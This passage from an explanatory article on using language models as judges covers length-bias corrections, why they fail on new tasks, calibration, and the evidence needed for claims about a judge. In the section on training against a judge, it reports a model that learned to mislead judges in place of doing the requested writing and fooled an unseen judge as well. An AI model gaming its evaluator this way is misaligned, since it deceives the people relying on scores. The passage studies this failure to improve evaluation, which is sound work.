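
Here *X* is a feature such as length, and γ is how much more weight the judge gives it than people do. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate β and γ, with confidence intervals. Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.3 for every extra 100 words. If the judge prefers answer A by 0.5 and A is 200 words longer, the adjusted difference is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The estimated chance that a person prefers A drops from 62% to about 48%.

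Maia Polo and colleagues tested this correction with six judges on two benchmarks and found that it improved agreement with people. They argue that it should remove only the differences between the judge's preferences and people's. If people also prefer clear headings, removing the judge's preference for them would reduce its agreement with people.

No correction can supply information that the judge doesn't have. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared a small judge's scores with GPT-5's on 49 pairs. The small judge tied on 47% of the pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 were comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge was right on four of the remaining eight untied pairs.

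### Why a correction may fail on a new task

Suppose a judge overstates model A's win rate on advice questions by 8 points because A writes more than readers want. On stories, readers may enjoy the extra detail, and the judge's 54% win rate for A may be right. Subtracting 8 points would lower it to 46% and rank the wrong model first.

If a judge prefers long stories to short ones, we can't tell from its verdicts whether the long stories are better or the judge favors length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that when every answer has its own quality score, comparisons fit both explanations equally well. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. A length correction therefore depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. The same correction helped on LLMBar, where tempting but wrong answers make that assumption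 reasonable, but made results worse on the summaries in SummEval and the chatbot replies in Nectar.

(Remeli and Hardt's correction avoids part of this problem. They give each model a single strength, and its answers vary in length, so the data can show how strongly length predicts a win. But the data still can't show whether the longer answers deserved to win.)

Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to write the same content at two lengths, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the presentation. This is practical for factual answers but hard for stories. The other is to collect at least ten trusted labels for each combination of judge, feature and task, and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In 6,000 decisions, no harmful correction passed this check, though the sample can't rule out a rate of up to 6%.

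A few labels from the new task can help more than many from the old one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, adjusted judges' stated probabilities to match how often they were right. An adjustment fitted on another task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for one fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The difference in a judge's accuracy between two tasks didn't predict whether an adjustment would carry over, since adjustments could have opposite results even when that difference was the same.

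*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a direct test in which the developer applies the old correction to a new group of answers, collects some true labels and checks whether the average remaining error is zero. In an experiment on code, GPT-4o-mini predicted whether programs would pass their tests. The correction failed for two of the systems that wrote the programs, one of which was GPT-4o-mini itself. Including the failed cases would have made the error two to three times as large.

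For stories, a developer could run this test on about 100 pairs with human votes. The margin of error would be nearly 10 points, so passing would rule out only a large bias. The average bias could also be zero because the judge overrates one model and underrates another, so the developer should check each model separately, which takes more human votes.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates the judge on many overlapping groups of answers at once, including unnamed groups, to address errors that cancel out. Its guarantee covers groups whose errors the available data can represent, so it may not cover a kind of roleplay that is missing from the calibration data.

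### Training a model to please the judge

None of the answers in these tests were written to score well with the judge. Training a model with the judge reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Even picking the draft that the judge ranks highest out of several does this to some extent. If quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the chosen draft's apparent lead is error. Training can go much further, because it can produce kinds of answer that were not in the validation data.

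In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, to imitate its scores. They then used each small judge to train other models and scored those models' outputs with gpt-oss-120b.

Models trained with a judge that didn't reason kept scoring higher with that judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With a reasoning judge, both scores rose. The two kinds of judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers, so that agreement didn't predict which would be useful for training.

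The success of the reasoning judges was misleading too. One of the trained models was based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. On Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing prompts, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time according to GPT-4.1, and it ranked above o4-mini and Gemini 2.5. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had learned a systematic way of misleading judges instead of doing the writing the prompts asked for.

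This result is more worrying because the researchers had already strengthened the scoring instructions after seeing similar behaviour in early tests. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, so a second judge is not a safe check on the first.

This experiment used another model as the standard of quality, so it doesn't measure how far judges' scores diverge from human preferences during training. The failure here was obvious to anyone who read the answers, but it would be harder to catch a model that learned to add slightly too much imagery because the judge scores it higher.

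To test a judge properly, a developer would train a model against it and save copies along the way. People would then compare each copy's answers to new prompts with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which. If the judge is a good training signal, people's preference for the trained model should grow along with the judge's. If the judge's score keeps rising after people's preference levels off or falls, training should stop where people's preference stopped growing. A test that takes less compute skips the training, has the judge pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 drafts, and checks whether readers like the picks more as the number of drafts grows.

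A developer who only wants to rank models also has reason to run this test, because other developers may train their models against the same judge.

### What each claim requires

| Claim about the judge | Evidence it requires | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks distant models correctly | Agreement with human rankings on the new task type, for models from several developers and levels of strength | High rank agreement on mathematics or exam questions |
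| It ranks close models correctly | The correct order on many close pairs of models, with enough human votes on each pair to establish which model is better | A high tau over models that differ widely |
| It picks the better of two answers | Pair-level accuracy on answers of similar quality, well above simple baselines and close to that of qualified readers | A correct ranking of models, or stable verdicts |
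| It works as a training signal | Blind human comparisons showing that people like the model more as the judge's score rises | High accuracy on a fixed set of answers, or approval from another judge |
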